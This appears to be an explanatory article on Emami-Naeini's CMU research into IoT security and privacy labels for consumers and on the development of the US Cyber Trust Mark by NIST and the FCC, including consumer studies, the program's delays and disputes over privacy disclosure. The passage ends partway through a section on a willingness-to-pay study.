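# Pardis Emami-Naeini's Device Labels and the US Cyber Trust Mark

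## The security and privacy label and how it was designed

A security and privacy label is a short, standardized summary of a connected product's protections and of what its maker does with the data it collects, intended for people to read before they buy. The labels are for Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are consumer goods with a sensor or actuator and a network connection, such as smart thermostats, doorbell cameras, voice-controlled speakers, and light bulbs with a presence sensor. They are modeled on the nutrition panel on packaged food, which gives shoppers facts they cannot get by looking at the food, in the same format every time.

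Shoppers can compare security cameras on price and picture quality, but it is much harder to learn how long the manufacturer will fix security flaws, whether every unit ships with the same password, or which other companies receive the footage. Ignorance of these details has had effects well beyond the home. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked machines, infected hundreds of thousands of IoT devices, partly because of insecure default passwords. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Informative Security and Privacy “Nutrition” Label* that better-informed owners could have limited such attacks. Owners mostly had no way of knowing about these problems, though the claim may still be optimistic because they would also have had to care.

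Pardis Emami-Naeini, the first author of that article, earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in 2020 and is now an assistant professor at Duke University. Emami-Naeini is first author on all the main papers about the label, while CMU's *CyLab presents at White House’s launch of new IoT cybersecurity labeling system* (2023) names two CMU professors, Lorrie Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal, as leaders of the team that developed it. Hanan Hibshi, Janarth Dheenadhayalan and Henry Dixon each co-wrote at least one of the studies.

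### Seals, grades and descriptions

The word "label" covers different things. One is a binary mark, a seal that a product either has or lacks. To get Finland's mark, a manufacturer fills in a compliance form and the national cybersecurity center assesses its claims. The US Cyber Trust Mark is also binary on the package, but it includes a QR code that leads to more detail. A Consumer Technology Association (CTA) standard, *Design Requirements for a Label for IoT Devices* (2025), sets the format.

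A graded label ranks products, as Singapore's does with four levels. At the lowest level, the manufacturer declares that the product meets basic requirements, such as having no default password, and at the highest, outside testers try to break into the product.

The CMU label is descriptive. It lists facts and leaves shoppers to judge them, much as a nutrition panel gives the grams of sugar without calling the cereal bad. Unlike a seal, a descriptive label can serve two people who want different things from the same camera, but they have to do far more work to use it. Most of the team's research went into finding out how much information shoppers can take in and which facts are worth including.

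### What buyers considered and what they could not find

The work began when Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues (2019) interviewed 24 owners of smart home devices or wearables for *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*. The interviewers first asked what each person had bought, what had influenced the decision and what had bothered them since, and only then raised privacy and security.

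Only eight of the 24 participants had weighed privacy or security while comparing products. Another eleven started to worry after the purchase, typically because of a news story, a friend's remark or a device that behaved unexpectedly, and five never worried. One woman covered her laptop camera with a sticker but couldn't cover her home camera because she needed the picture. Those who had looked for privacy and security information before buying said it was difficult or impossible to find.

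The interviewees named 16 factors that had influenced their purchases, including brand, reliability and customer reviews. When they ranked these factors using cards, privacy and security came just behind features and price. I would not rely on this ranking, and the researchers do not either, because the interviewers added cards for privacy and security even when interviewees had not mentioned them, and by then the interviews had been almost entirely about those two topics.

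Almost all of them also said they would pay 10 to 30 percent more for a device that came with the information, though they did not have to spend any money.

How much people said security and privacy would influence a purchase depended heavily on the product. In a follow-up survey, 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated how much various factors would influence three hypothetical purchases, from 1 (no influence) to 5 (a lot). Security averaged 4.03 for a security camera, 3.47 for a thermostat and 2.52 for a toothbrush. Privacy averaged 3.91, 3.37 and 2.55 for the same products. The ratings probably differed because people consider camera footage sensitive and brushing data harmless.

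The interviewees also tried out a paper prototype of the label. Nearly all looked first at its star ratings from independent laboratories. They judged the security lines mainly by convenience, preferring fingerprints to passwords. Most could not tell aggregated data from anonymous data. The team replaced "granularity" with "level of detail" because the word confused people.

### How 22 experts and 15 consumers shaped the contents

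The team had filled that prototype with items from earlier literature. For *Ask the Experts* (2020), Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues consulted 22 privacy and security specialists from companies, universities, government and non-governmental organizations to settle the label's contents. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see an anonymous summary of the group's views before answering again.

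In round one, each expert gave an hour-long interview, proposing attributes (single facts for the label, such as automatic security updates) and then reviewing earlier interviewees' proposals. The list grew to 47 attributes and stopped growing after the twentieth interview. In round two, 17 of the experts gave reasons for and against a random third of the attributes. In round three, 21 of them read those reasons, rated another random third and assigned each attribute to either the primary layer, printed on the package, or the secondary layer, reached online through a link or QR code.

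Each attribute therefore got about seven votes, and four made a majority. That is weak evidence of consensus, and the team acknowledges accepting less consensus to keep the surveys shorter. A majority voted to include 30 attributes and to exclude 17. So 47 is the number of candidates, although the team sometimes describes it in later papers as the number of attributes that belong on the label.

Experts put an attribute on the primary layer when they thought shoppers needed it to make a decision and could understand it at a glance. Twelve qualified, including the type of data collected, the end date for security updates and the use of a default password. Another thirteen, such as retention time and what a company could infer from the data, went on the secondary layer, mostly because they needed more explanation. Some technical attributes were included to hold companies accountable. One expert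 argued that if companies had to list their open network ports, "there would be an incentive to make them few."

The researchers changed some of what the experts had voted for. They dropped the warranty period, which has little to do with security, and moved the purpose of data collection and the place of storage up to the primary layer, citing earlier research on what people care about. They also removed the privacy and security ratings, which the experts had wanted on the package, because no organization was rating a wide range of IoT devices. Some experts had doubts about star ratings too. One predicted that "everybody's gonna figure out how to get the five star," and another preferred a minimum standard, arguing that nobody wants a space heater with a 70 percent score for setting the house on fire.

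Fifteen consumers then examined boxes for two fictitious security cameras. In the largest change that followed, the team moved the lists of who buys and receives the data back to the package. Experts had disagreed about where to put these lists, some noting that they change often, and the team had tried them on the secondary layer. But all 15 consumers were troubled to learn that their information could be shared and sold, and eight said the buyers and recipients were among the most important facts for their decision. The team also added a link to the privacy policies of compatible platforms such as Alexa. Consumers did not understand "bug bounty," a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so the team changed the term to "vulnerability disclosure and management."

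They also wanted to keep most of the technical entries they did not understand. One man had no idea what TCP and UDP were (they are basic internet protocols) but said he could ask on Reddit.

### The finished label, line by line

CMU's *Label Generator*, a free web tool, produces version 1.0 of the label from a form that the manufacturer fills in. The table shows the label's primary layer, from top to bottom, as it might read for an imaginary home security camera. Most of the wording comes from values that the team tested.

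| Line on the primary layer | Entry for the camera | What it means for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Product identification | Maker, name and model | Which product the label covers |
| Firmware version and update date | 2.1, updated in June | Which version of the built-in software the label describes |
| Place of manufacture | Country | Origin of the device |
| Security updates | Automatic, until 2030 | Fixes arrive without effort, then stop |
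| Access control | Multi-factor authentication | Logging in takes a second proof besides the password |
| Sensor data collection | Visual, audio | The kinds of data the device senses |
| Sensor type | Camera, microphone | The hardware that does the sensing |
| Purpose | Device function | Why the company collects the data |
| Data stored on the device | None | Nothing stays in the camera itself |
| Data stored in the cloud | Identified | The company's servers hold footage linked to a person |
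| Data shared with | Third parties | Other companies receive data |
| Data sold to | None | No company buys it |
| Other collected data | Login information | Data from outside the sensors |
| Privacy policy | Web link | The full legal text |
| Detailed label | Web link and QR code | The way to the secondary layer |

The sensor line can tell buyers about sensors they wouldn't expect, even if it looks trivial for a camera. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite Google's Nest Secure hub, which contained a microphone that Google had failed to mention. The generator also starts every field at "Not disclosed," so the label still shows those words if a manufacturer skips a question.

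The secondary layer includes entries on data retention, the linking of data with other sources, children's data, security audits, open ports, the list of software and hardware components, and whether the device works without an internet connection. Readers can open each entry for more detail.

The form follows a specification that defines each attribute and its permitted values. Emami-Naeini and colleagues based the specification on more than 70 standards and guidelines, which mention each security attribute 20 times on average and each privacy attribute only five times. Manufacturers can download the completed label in machine-readable formats, and the team built a phone app that uses these formats to compare devices side by side and warn users about attributes they want to avoid.

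### Which lines change minds

Fifteen interviews could show that people understood the label, but not which lines mattered most. To find out, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, described in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception* (2021), and kept the answers of 1,371 participants. Each participant imagined buying a smart speaker or a smart light bulb for themselves, a relative or a friend, with the expected features and at a price within budget. The label on the box had a single line, with a plain explanation, and participants rated on five-point scales how that line changed how risky the device seemed and how willing they were to buy it.

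Everyone went through this three times with different lines, drawn at random from 33. These covered 16 attributes, nearly all of them in two versions, the most protective value and the least protective one. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 4,113 responses for each question:

logit Pr(Y ≤ j) = αⱼ − u − (β_line + β_device + β_recipient + β_ownership + β_order)

Y is the answer, and αⱼ marks the boundary between answer j and the next one up. The term u is the participant's general tendency, and each β is the effect of one feature of the scenario. Raising e to the power of β gives an odds ratio. For data sold to third parties, β is 3.28, so the odds of reporting more risk were about 26.6 times those for the comparison line, "purpose: device function."

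| Line on the label | Odds ratio for risk | Odds ratio for willingness to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to third parties | 26.58 (more risk) | 24.05 (less willing) |
| No access control | 19.11 (more risk) | 16.28 (less willing) |
| Shared with third parties | 13.07 (more risk) | 10.80 (less willing) |
| No security updates | 9.58 (more risk) | 8.41 (less willing) |
| Not shared with anyone | 50.91 (less risk) | 18.54 (more willing) |
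| No retention in the cloud | 50.91 (less risk) | 13.74 (more willing) |
| Multi-factor authentication | 45.60 (less risk) | 8.25 (more willing) |
| Automatic security updates | 9.87 (less risk) | 4.26 (more willing) |

The comparison line was itself alarming, with a 41 percent probability of raising perceived risk. An odds ratio of 26.6 increases that probability to roughly 95 percent, which is a large change but far less than a 26-fold increase. The protective lines also look stronger against an alarming comparison than they would against a neutral one, so the ratios are better for ranking the lines than for judging how strong any of them is.

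Perceived risk generally changed more than willingness to buy. Emami-Naeini and colleagues state that this held for all of the least protective values, but their results show two exceptions. Collecting data for monetization reduced willingness to buy (8.94) more than it raised perceived risk (6.11), and the same was narrowly true of drawing additional inferences from the data. Multi-factor authentication followed the general pattern. It reassured 89 percent of those who saw it, but many did not want to use it. One participant wondered what would happen when his wife or a guest wanted to use the speaker.

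Some lines on the label did not affect people as intended. Listing the average time to patch (how long a company takes to fix a known flaw) raised perceived risk even when it was one month, which industry guidelines treat as acceptable for severe flaws. More than half of those who saw the one-month figure did not know whether it was fast or slow. A few people thought that needing patches proved a product was bad, and five of 125 thought a device with no security updates must already be as secure as possible. Listing "device function" as the purpose of data collection was meant to be reassuring, but only 15 of 123 participants thought it lowered the risk, largely because the others did not trust companies to limit themselves to that purpose.

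In response, the team recommended moving retention to the primary layer, explaining on the secondary layer why devices need updates, and continuing to leave out time to patch, which had never been on the label. It wanted to test these recommendations before adopting them. The version 1.0 label that the generator produces has no separate line for retention on the primary layer.

The experiment's main weakness is that participants did not actually buy anything. Emami-Naeini and colleagues point to earlier research in which stated intentions tracked real purchases, but they expect their own figures to be exaggerated. A single line on an otherwise empty label gets more attention than it would among a dozen others, and the scenario excluded price and features, which the 2019 interviewees had ranked highest. The questions primed people to think about risk, and willingness to buy fell from one scenario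 to the next. The participants were also somewhat younger and better educated than the US population, and Mechanical Turk workers tend to worry more about privacy.

The ranking of the attributes is probably more reliable than the size of their effects, since all participants faced the same artificial conditions. In 2022, the team still did not know whether the label changes what people do in a shop. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues later tested part of this question in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), giving 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly.

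## From Executive Order 14028 to the FCC's labeling program

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, on May 12, 2021, two years after the first of the CMU studies. Two of its passages dealt with labels for connected devices. Section 4(s) called for pilot programs to teach the public about the security of these devices. Section 4(t) directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify criteria for a consumer label.

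The criteria had to reflect "increasingly comprehensive levels of testing and assessment" and fit with labels that manufacturers already used. NIST also had to consider how easy the label would be for consumers to use and how to get as many manufacturers as possible to take part. Each extra test makes a label more meaningful but gives manufacturers another reason not to take part, so these goals conflict to some extent. Neither passage mentions privacy or research on labels, so the order provides no evidence that the CMU studies prompted it.

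NIST started from its own earlier baseline for IoT devices and reviewed international standards and news reports about hacked products. It released two drafts in 2021, held a workshop on each and invited written comments. It then published *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) Products* in February 2022. In May, NIST sent the White House a review of the pilot effort, which the order also required.

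### Ten outcomes and a binary mark

NIST recommended ten criteria. The first six in the table concern the product, including its phone app and the company's servers, and the last four concern the manufacturer.

| Criterion | What it would mean for a home security camera |
|---|---|
| Asset identification | The owner can identify the camera, and the system keeps a current list of its connected parts |
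| Product configuration | The owner can change the settings and go back to a secure default |
| Data protection | The camera, app and servers keep footage from unauthorized people, and the owner can delete it |
| Interface access control | Only authorized people and systems can connect |
| Software update | Every part can receive and verify fixes |
| Cybersecurity state awareness | The system records events that could reveal an attack |
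| Documentation | The manufacturer keeps records of components, known risks and terms of support |
| Information and query reception | The manufacturer has a contact point for questions and reports of flaws |
| Information dissemination | The manufacturer announces new flaws, breaches and the end of support |
| Product education and awareness | The manufacturer explains how to set up, maintain and dispose of the camera securely |

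These are outcomes, and NIST mostly left the methods open. It did not require a particular kind of encryption or login, reasoning that products differ widely and good solutions change over time. But a laboratory cannot test an outcome directly, so somebody has to turn "only authorized people can connect" into a test that a camera can pass or fail.

NIST assigned that job to a "scheme owner," a public or private body that would run the program. NIST did not want to be the scheme owner, and it did not design a label or choose a method for checking products. Those methods range from the manufacturer's own declaration to certification by an outside organization.

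The criteria contain little about the kind of privacy that mattered to the CMU participants. They protect data from intruders but would not stop a manufacturer from selling footage to another company over a secure connection. The manufacturer has to document what data the product handles, though NIST noted that it need not share all such records with consumers. One of NIST's examples involves fitness trackers that exposed the locations of military personnel, even when the owners had chosen private settings. NIST traced this to faulty software, unsecured storage and weak methods of removing identities. These are all security problems, whereas the sale of data to third parties, which alarmed the CMU participants the most, can happen when the software works perfectly.

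NIST recommended that the label be a binary mark plus a web address or scannable code leading to more detail online. It wanted people to be able to use the label without any knowledge of cybersecurity. This fits awkwardly with the order's request for increasing levels of testing, which sounds more like a graded label. NIST left grades to the scheme owner because it saw no single way to define the higher ones. They could depend, for example, on how risky a type of product is or on how thoroughly a product has been tested.

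A binary mark also helps shoppers compare only labeled products with unlabeled ones, and even that comparison can mislead. NIST wanted an education campaign to explain that a labeled product is not necessarily more secure than an unlabeled one, whose manufacturer might not have applied for the label. Many shoppers seem unlikely to learn this from the seal itself, since it is meant to spare them from reading.

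NIST's paper cites none of the CMU group's work, but it cites no other academic studies of labels either, so the omission is limited evidence that the group had no influence. Its eight references are to the executive order, NIST's own reports, two standards, a catalog of attack techniques and Singapore's labeling scheme. NIST advised testing any label on consumers before and after its introduction, and warned that stated intentions to buy may differ from actual behavior. The CMU team had acknowledged the same problem in its own experiment, but this caution is common in consumer research and does not show that NIST had read the study. Researchers could also affect the text through the workshops and written comments without being cited.

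### From the White House to the FCC

In October 2022, the White House brought companies, researchers and government agencies together to discuss a national label. In July 2023, it announced the US Cyber Trust Mark, and CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, presented at the launch event. That presentation is the strongest sign of a connection between the research and the program, because it shows that officials knew of the CMU work and wanted it on display. However, NIST had recommended a binary mark with details available online more than a year before the launch.

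The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, became the scheme owner. It published a proposal in August 2023 and adopted the rules in March 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) establishes a voluntary program for wireless consumer products, with a mark on the package and a QR code that links to a public registry of product information.

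The choice of agency affected which products can qualify. The FCC relied on its power over devices that could interfere with radio communications, arguing that hackers can turn insecure wireless devices into signal jammers. It therefore left out wired devices, at least for now, even though a wired camera can have the same weak password as a wireless one. It also excluded medical devices and motor vehicles, which other agencies regulate, and equipment on a federal list of national security risks.

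The FCC adopted NIST's definition of an IoT product, which covers the app, the servers and any other parts the device needs for its smart features. No commenter opposed that choice. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, argued that a company that uses an app and cloud connection to sell a device should have to secure them too.

### How a product earns the mark

The process depends on a standard and a set of tests, which the program's Lead Administrator recommends and the FCC must approve. The Lead Administrator is a private body that also coordinates the program and plans its publicity. Once the standard exists, the FCC's order requires a manufacturer to have an accredited and recognized laboratory test the product, and then to apply to a Cybersecurity Label Administrator, one of several private organizations that can grant or refuse use of the label. If the administrator approves,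 the manufacturer can put the mark and QR code on the product's packaging.

In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, Collins (2026) interviewed Grace Burkard, director of operations at the current Lead Administrator. Burkard said the laboratories will test the app and cloud services along with the device. She acknowledged that the mark cannot guarantee security, since new flaws keep appearing after a test.

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) lists what each administrator must do before it can approve a product. It must sign a trademark agreement, prepare a plan for managing its own cybersecurity risks and obtain accreditation specific to the program. Accreditation is due six months after the FCC's standards and testing procedures take effect. Until it meets these requirements, the administrator's own approval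 is conditional, and it cannot authorize anyone to use the mark.

Labeling therefore cannot begin until the standard is set, a task NIST left to the scheme owner in 2022. The FCC has had a legal framework since 2024 and conditionally approved administrators since December of that year, but manufacturers still cannot complete the process. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates the program's launch to January 2025, which is correct for the public launch but could suggest that products have carried the mark since then.

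### The loss of the first Lead Administrator

The FCC chose UL Solutions, a large American testing and certification company, as Lead Administrator in December 2024. UL sent the FCC recommendations on technical requirements and label design in June 2025, according to Covington's *FCC opens application window for new Cyber Trust Mark program lead administrator* (2026).

By then Brendan Carr, whom President Trump had made FCC chairman, was raising concerns about UL's ties to China, and the agency opened a national security review. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* quotes Carr arguing at the FCC's November 2025 meeting that an administrator should be "pretty clean in terms of concerns about ties back into China." It also reports an objection from Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, who thought the FCC could have dealt with any risk from UL without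 pausing the program.

The industry expected the pause to end soon. Mike Bergman of the Consumer Technology Association, the trade group behind the standard for the label's format, predicted that the FCC would ask for comments on the technical requirements "relatively soon" (Friedman, 2025, *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program*). UL withdrew the next month, effective December 19. One of the 11 conditionally approved label administrators had already left in August, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026).

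In April 2026, the FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance, a US nonprofit that certifies IoT products and was already a conditionally approved administrator. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) makes clear that the job comes with no federal money. The label administrators will share ioXt's costs, although they cannot yet approve products. ioXt could build on UL's recommendations, which FCC staff were still reviewing and planned to release for public comment. The FCC conditionally approved two more administrators in August and left applications open.

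### The October 2026 proposal

On October 27, 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how the program should operate, and Carr put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge of the rollout. Comments are due on December 23, and replies about two weeks later.

The biggest disagreement so far is about how long a certification should last. A committee of stakeholders recommended five years, arguing that a shorter period would burden manufacturers. The FCC bureau that runs the program prefers three, saying that five "does not adequately align with the fast-paced nature of IoT threat evolution." At each renewal, the manufacturer would have to show that the product meets current requirements, including any adopted since its last certification. The bureau is also considering checking baby monitors, home security cameras and goods marketed to children more often after they go on sale. These details are from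 Nextgov's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

A shorter renewal period only partly solves the problem that worries the bureau. Attackers can exploit a new flaw within days, so a three-year-old certification could also be badly out of date. Between renewals, owners depend on the manufacturer to keep updating the device, and checks after sale are a better way to find out whether it is doing so. Renewal does, however, stop a manufacturer from selling an old design for years under a standard that the program has since tightened.

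The notice also asks about the label's placement, counterfeit labels, consumer complaints and what happens when an administrator quits, as has happened in the past year. The FCC's list of topics, quoted by Geller (2026) in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, does not include the security controls and test methods. Three days after the notice came out, the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that these, along with the registry, "remain to be worked out."

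No labeled product is on sale as of early December 2026 because no administrator has the authority to approve one yet. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late October, in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, that Trusty hopes to see labeled products reach shoppers within a year. The FCC forecasts late 2027. That is possible, but it leaves about a year to settle the standard, accredit the administrators, prepare the laboratories and test the first products. The dispute over UL has already delayed the program by more than a year.

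### Whether manufacturers will want it

Manufacturers will have to decide whether the mark is worth the cost of testing. The FCC expects the mark to help sales but declined to shield participants from lawsuits. A company whose marked camera gets hacked could still face claims under state law, and Wiley points out that the mark is itself a statement about security that a plaintiff could use.

Federal purchasing could provide a stronger incentive. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to prepare rules requiring consumer IoT products sold to the government to carry the mark by January 4, 2027. President Trump kept that goal in a June 2025 order. A month before the deadline, vendors have no way to obtain the mark, so agencies cannot enforce the requirement on time. It is uncertain whether the requirement will take effect later.

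Even an adopted rule might be hard to apply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how 22 agencies track their networked devices. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that, two years after the deadline for the first version of the inventory, 15 had set one up and only seven had met all the inventory requirements. An agency that does not know which connected devices it owns will have trouble checking whether the new ones carry a label.

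### How much the research influenced the program

Emami-Naeini's account and the citation for the Norm Hardy Prize, which the nonprofit Foresight Institute awards for work on usable security, both link the label research to the federal program. An author can reliably report meetings and presentations but is less likely to know why an agency chose one design over another, and a prize committee usually knows even less. The prize is better evidence of the work's standing among people who care about usable security than of what happened inside NIST or the FCC.

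The research came early enough to have influenced the program. The team had published its interviews and its expert study before the 2021 order, and CyLab took part in the 2023 launch, eight months before the FCC adopted its rules. The research could plausibly have helped persuade officials that a label for IoT devices was feasible, because the CMU team had already built one and tested it on consumers. But Finland and Singapore also had working labels by then, and officials could have drawn the same conclusion from those.

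The FCC's label most clearly resembles the CMU label in its structure, a short label on the package with a QR code that leads to more detail. The FCC also plans to disclose the length of security support through the QR code, while the CMU label prints it on the package. Both features could have come from elsewhere. When NIST recommended a link to online detail, it cited the web address on Singapore's label as an example, and its own criteria for manufacturers included support periods. An official statement that a particular feature came from the CMU findings would be better evidence of influence, but NIST made none in the paper that recommended the program's basic design.

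The differences are larger. The CMU label describes a product, while the Cyber Trust Mark certifies that it meets a minimum security standard. The federal mark is stronger in one respect, because an accredited laboratory has to test the product and a label administrator then has to approve it, whereas a manufacturer can fill in the CMU label by itself. But the CMU label also covers what the company does with people's data. The federal mark doesn't, so a company that sells its customers' footage could put the same mark on its cameras as one that never shares it.

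## What the label should disclose, where, and whether it should be mandatory

The missing privacy information matters most when a product collects data that its owner would not expect. Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini (2024) note in *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, an opinion piece for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that thermostats and smoke alarms sometimes contain microphones. Some manufacturers told the researchers they could imagine adding features later through an update that switches on undisclosed sensors.

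### Which facts to include

The FCC's 2024 order requires ten facts about each product in the registry behind the QR code:

- the product's name
- the manufacturer's name
- the date of its authorization and whether that is still valid
- the label administrator that approved it
- the laboratory that tested it
- how to change the default password, or a statement that the owner can't
- how to set the product up securely
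- whether security updates are automatic and, if not, how to get them
- the date until which the manufacturer promises to fix critical flaws, or a statement that the product is unsupported
- whether the manufacturer keeps a list of the product's hardware or software components

None of these would reveal the microphone. The last one comes closest, but it only requires the manufacturer to disclose whether it keeps a parts list, not what is on it. Later in 2024, the FCC asked for comments on the label's contents and the registry's design, and the registry is still unfinished, so the list could change.

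| What the thermostat's buyer wants to know | Mark alone | Registry | CMU label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a laboratory test it? | Yes | Yes, with the laboratory's name | Only if the manufacturer lists a security audit |
| When do security fixes stop? | No answer | A date, or a statement that it is unsupported | A date, on the package |
| Does it have a microphone? | No answer | No answer | Yes, under "sensor type" |
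| Why does the company collect sound? | No answer | No answer | The purpose, such as device function |
| Who else gets the data? | No answer | No answer | The kinds of companies that receive or buy it |

The answers in the last column depend on a manufacturer that fills in the form honestly and completely.

In August 2024, Consumer Reports, Carnegie Mellon University, New York University and the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FCC to add much of what the registry lacks. Cranor and Agarwal were among the eight people who signed the filing. Emami-Naeini did not sign it, although it cites the 2019 interview study.

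The signers wanted manufacturers to list every type of sensor, the data it collects, what the company could infer from that data about a person's location, health or habits, and the kinds of organizations that receive the data. They also wanted manufacturers to say whether the product encrypts data on the device, in the cloud and in transit, and whether owners can delete their data from both the device and the cloud. They called the lack of privacy information, especially about sensor data and its purpose, "a serious oversight." They also wanted to deny the mark to any product without a guaranteed support period, whereas the order only requires the manufacturer to disclose that there is none.

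They argue that the label should give more detail on privacy than on security because people use the two kinds of information differently. Most people are content to learn that a product is secure, and few want to judge its encryption themselves. But a buyer who knows that a thermostat has a microphone can put the thermostat in the hallway instead of the bedroom, or choose another model.

The signers are also only partly right that the factors with the most influence on buyers in the CMU studies were about privacy. In the 1,371-person experiment, only the sale of data alarmed people more than a lack of access control, which is a security feature. The studies are better evidence for including privacy on the label than for ranking it above security.

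Manufacturers have resisted putting privacy information on the label. According to Cranor and colleagues, some organizations in the industry groups working on the label wanted it to cover only device security. Communications Daily's *Consumer Groups Stress Need for Smart Device Labeling Program* (2023) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, the wireless trade group CTIA and others asked the FCC to base the program on existing NIST guidance. This would keep most facts about sharing and selling data off the label, since NIST's criteria hardly cover them.

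Many privacy claims are hard to check. A laboratory can open a thermostat and find the microphone, and it can test whether the device encrypts what it sends. But once the recordings are on the company's servers, no test of the thermostat will show who buys them. Cranor and colleagues hope that outside tools will compare the declarations in a machine-readable registry with how devices behave, which would work for network traffic but not for a private sale. The joint filing proposes a public record of complaints and gives manufacturers 20 days to correct an error before the case goes to the FCC. That would help once somebody had discovered the sale. Statements about data sales therefore deserve some suspicion, but the difficulty of checking them doesn't justify leaving sensors off the label.

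The researchers' argument from international trade is weaker. Many countries base their labels on a European standard, ETSI EN 303 645, that includes privacy requirements, and Cranor and colleagues expect manufacturers to have trouble selling globally if the US program leaves them out. But a thermostat that already meets the European standard would not become harder to sell just because the US program requires less. Companies would have trouble if they designed only for the US mark and later wanted to sell abroad.

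A registry with sensor data could also help people who never saw the device's box. The signers mention guests in rented rooms and survivors of domestic violence, who may need to find out which devices at home can record them. They want anyone to be able to retrieve the data automatically in a standard format so that, for example, a smart home hub could isolate devices whose security support has ended.

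### Whether a QR code is enough

Even a complete registry would not help thermostat buyers much if they never opened it. In the CMU team's video for the 2023 White House launch, a shopper compares two thermostats, each with a printed label next to the Cyber Trust Mark, and then scans a QR code for more information. So far, the program has adopted the mark and the QR code but not the printed label.

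Chen, Shu and colleagues (2024) compared three labels in *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, an online survey of 518 people who had bought IoT devices. Agarwal and Cranor were co-authors, but Emami-Naeini was not. One label had only the mark and a QR code, another added a few important facts, and the third was the full CMU label. The survey used three fictitious smart thermostats, and half the participants first received a short explanation of the mark and the code.

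Participants strongly preferred the two fuller labels, and most correctly answered questions about the facts on them. Few scanned the QR codes. The explanation helped people understand what the code was for but made them only slightly more likely to scan it. Some found scanning inconvenient, and others worried that the code might be unsafe.

The preference for fuller labels is weak evidence, because people lose nothing by asking for more information in a survey. The low rate of scanning is more informative, though people might make more effort when spending their own money. But shops add problems that a survey doesn't have, such as a poor phone connection and the difficulty of viewing two labels side by side on a small screen. Buyers also have little reason to look up something they don't suspect, so somebody who assumes that thermostats have no microphones won't scan a code to check.

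Manufacturers' two main objections to printing more are that the package lacks room and that the information could go out of date before somebody buys the product. The second objection is strong for the list of companies that receive data, which can change at any time, but weak for whether a thermostat has a microphone, which won't change while the box is on the shelf.

Cranor and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the package would leave out anything that the mark already implies. If the minimum standard required security updates, for example, the label would not need to mention them unless they were automatic. The researchers also suggested wrapping the mark's words around its shield and perhaps putting the QR code inside it. Larger boxes would carry more facts, but even the smallest would carry a notice about cameras and microphones. The US House of Representatives had already passed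 a bill requiring such a notice on devices in which buyers could not reasonably expect a camera or microphone.

However, putting more information on a label does not always leave buyers better informed. In a 180-person study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, participants explained some label entries in their own words before seeing the definitions. More than half thought "identifiable cloud storage" meant only they could log in and retrieve the data, when it means the company can link the data to them. Sixty percent misread "no access control," mostly because they thought it meant the manufacturer had no control over the device. Both entries are warnings, but many participants found them reassuring. An entry such as "contains a microphone" would be much harder to misunderstand.

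Minimal labels can mislead people too. In *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb analyzed 179 responses from US participants who saw a smart speaker from an invented brand. Some saw a box labeled with a shield and a QR code that did not work, while others saw a box with no label. Without the label, over 75 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the speaker's security, and over 75 percent about its privacy. With the label, both figures were below 45 percent. In the statistical model, the label cut the odds of reporting a higher level of concern by about three quarters.

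Around 70 percent of participants also called the label at least somewhat informative, although it contained no facts about the speaker. They had read that the government created the program to improve security and privacy transparency, so the shield had some meaning for them. Still, the drop in privacy concern is a problem for a mark that does not cover data sharing, because the thermostat's buyer could, without any reason, worry less about being recorded. More reassuringly, an earlier experiment by Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, found no sign in participants' comments that labels gave them a false sense of security.

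Chiang and colleagues also told some participants that independent auditors had checked the product, and others that the manufacturer had vouched for it. This made no measurable difference to their concern. With only about 26 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives no reason to think that shoppers will reward stricter checks. Chiang and colleagues conclude that programs should still require independent audits, as the FCC's does, because buyers seem to trust the label either way and may not notice when a product does not deserve it.

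### What buyers would pay, and what they assume about silence

The dispute over mandatory labels depends on what shoppers conclude when a product has no label. According to a well-known economic argument, they will infer that the product is worse. Suppose four companies make thermostats of different quality. The best one publishes its practices to stand out. Shoppers then think less of the other three, so the second best has a reason to publish too, and then the third. Eventually only the worst company has not published, and shoppers can tell that it is the worst. If this is right, the government does not need to require disclosure.

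In 2021, Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested what people would pay for a device. They told participants that the study was market research for a retailer. Participants were told they could earn a coupon for a new smart speaker or smoke detector that retailed for $60. The device did not exist. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and paid everyone a $10 bonus instead of the coupon.

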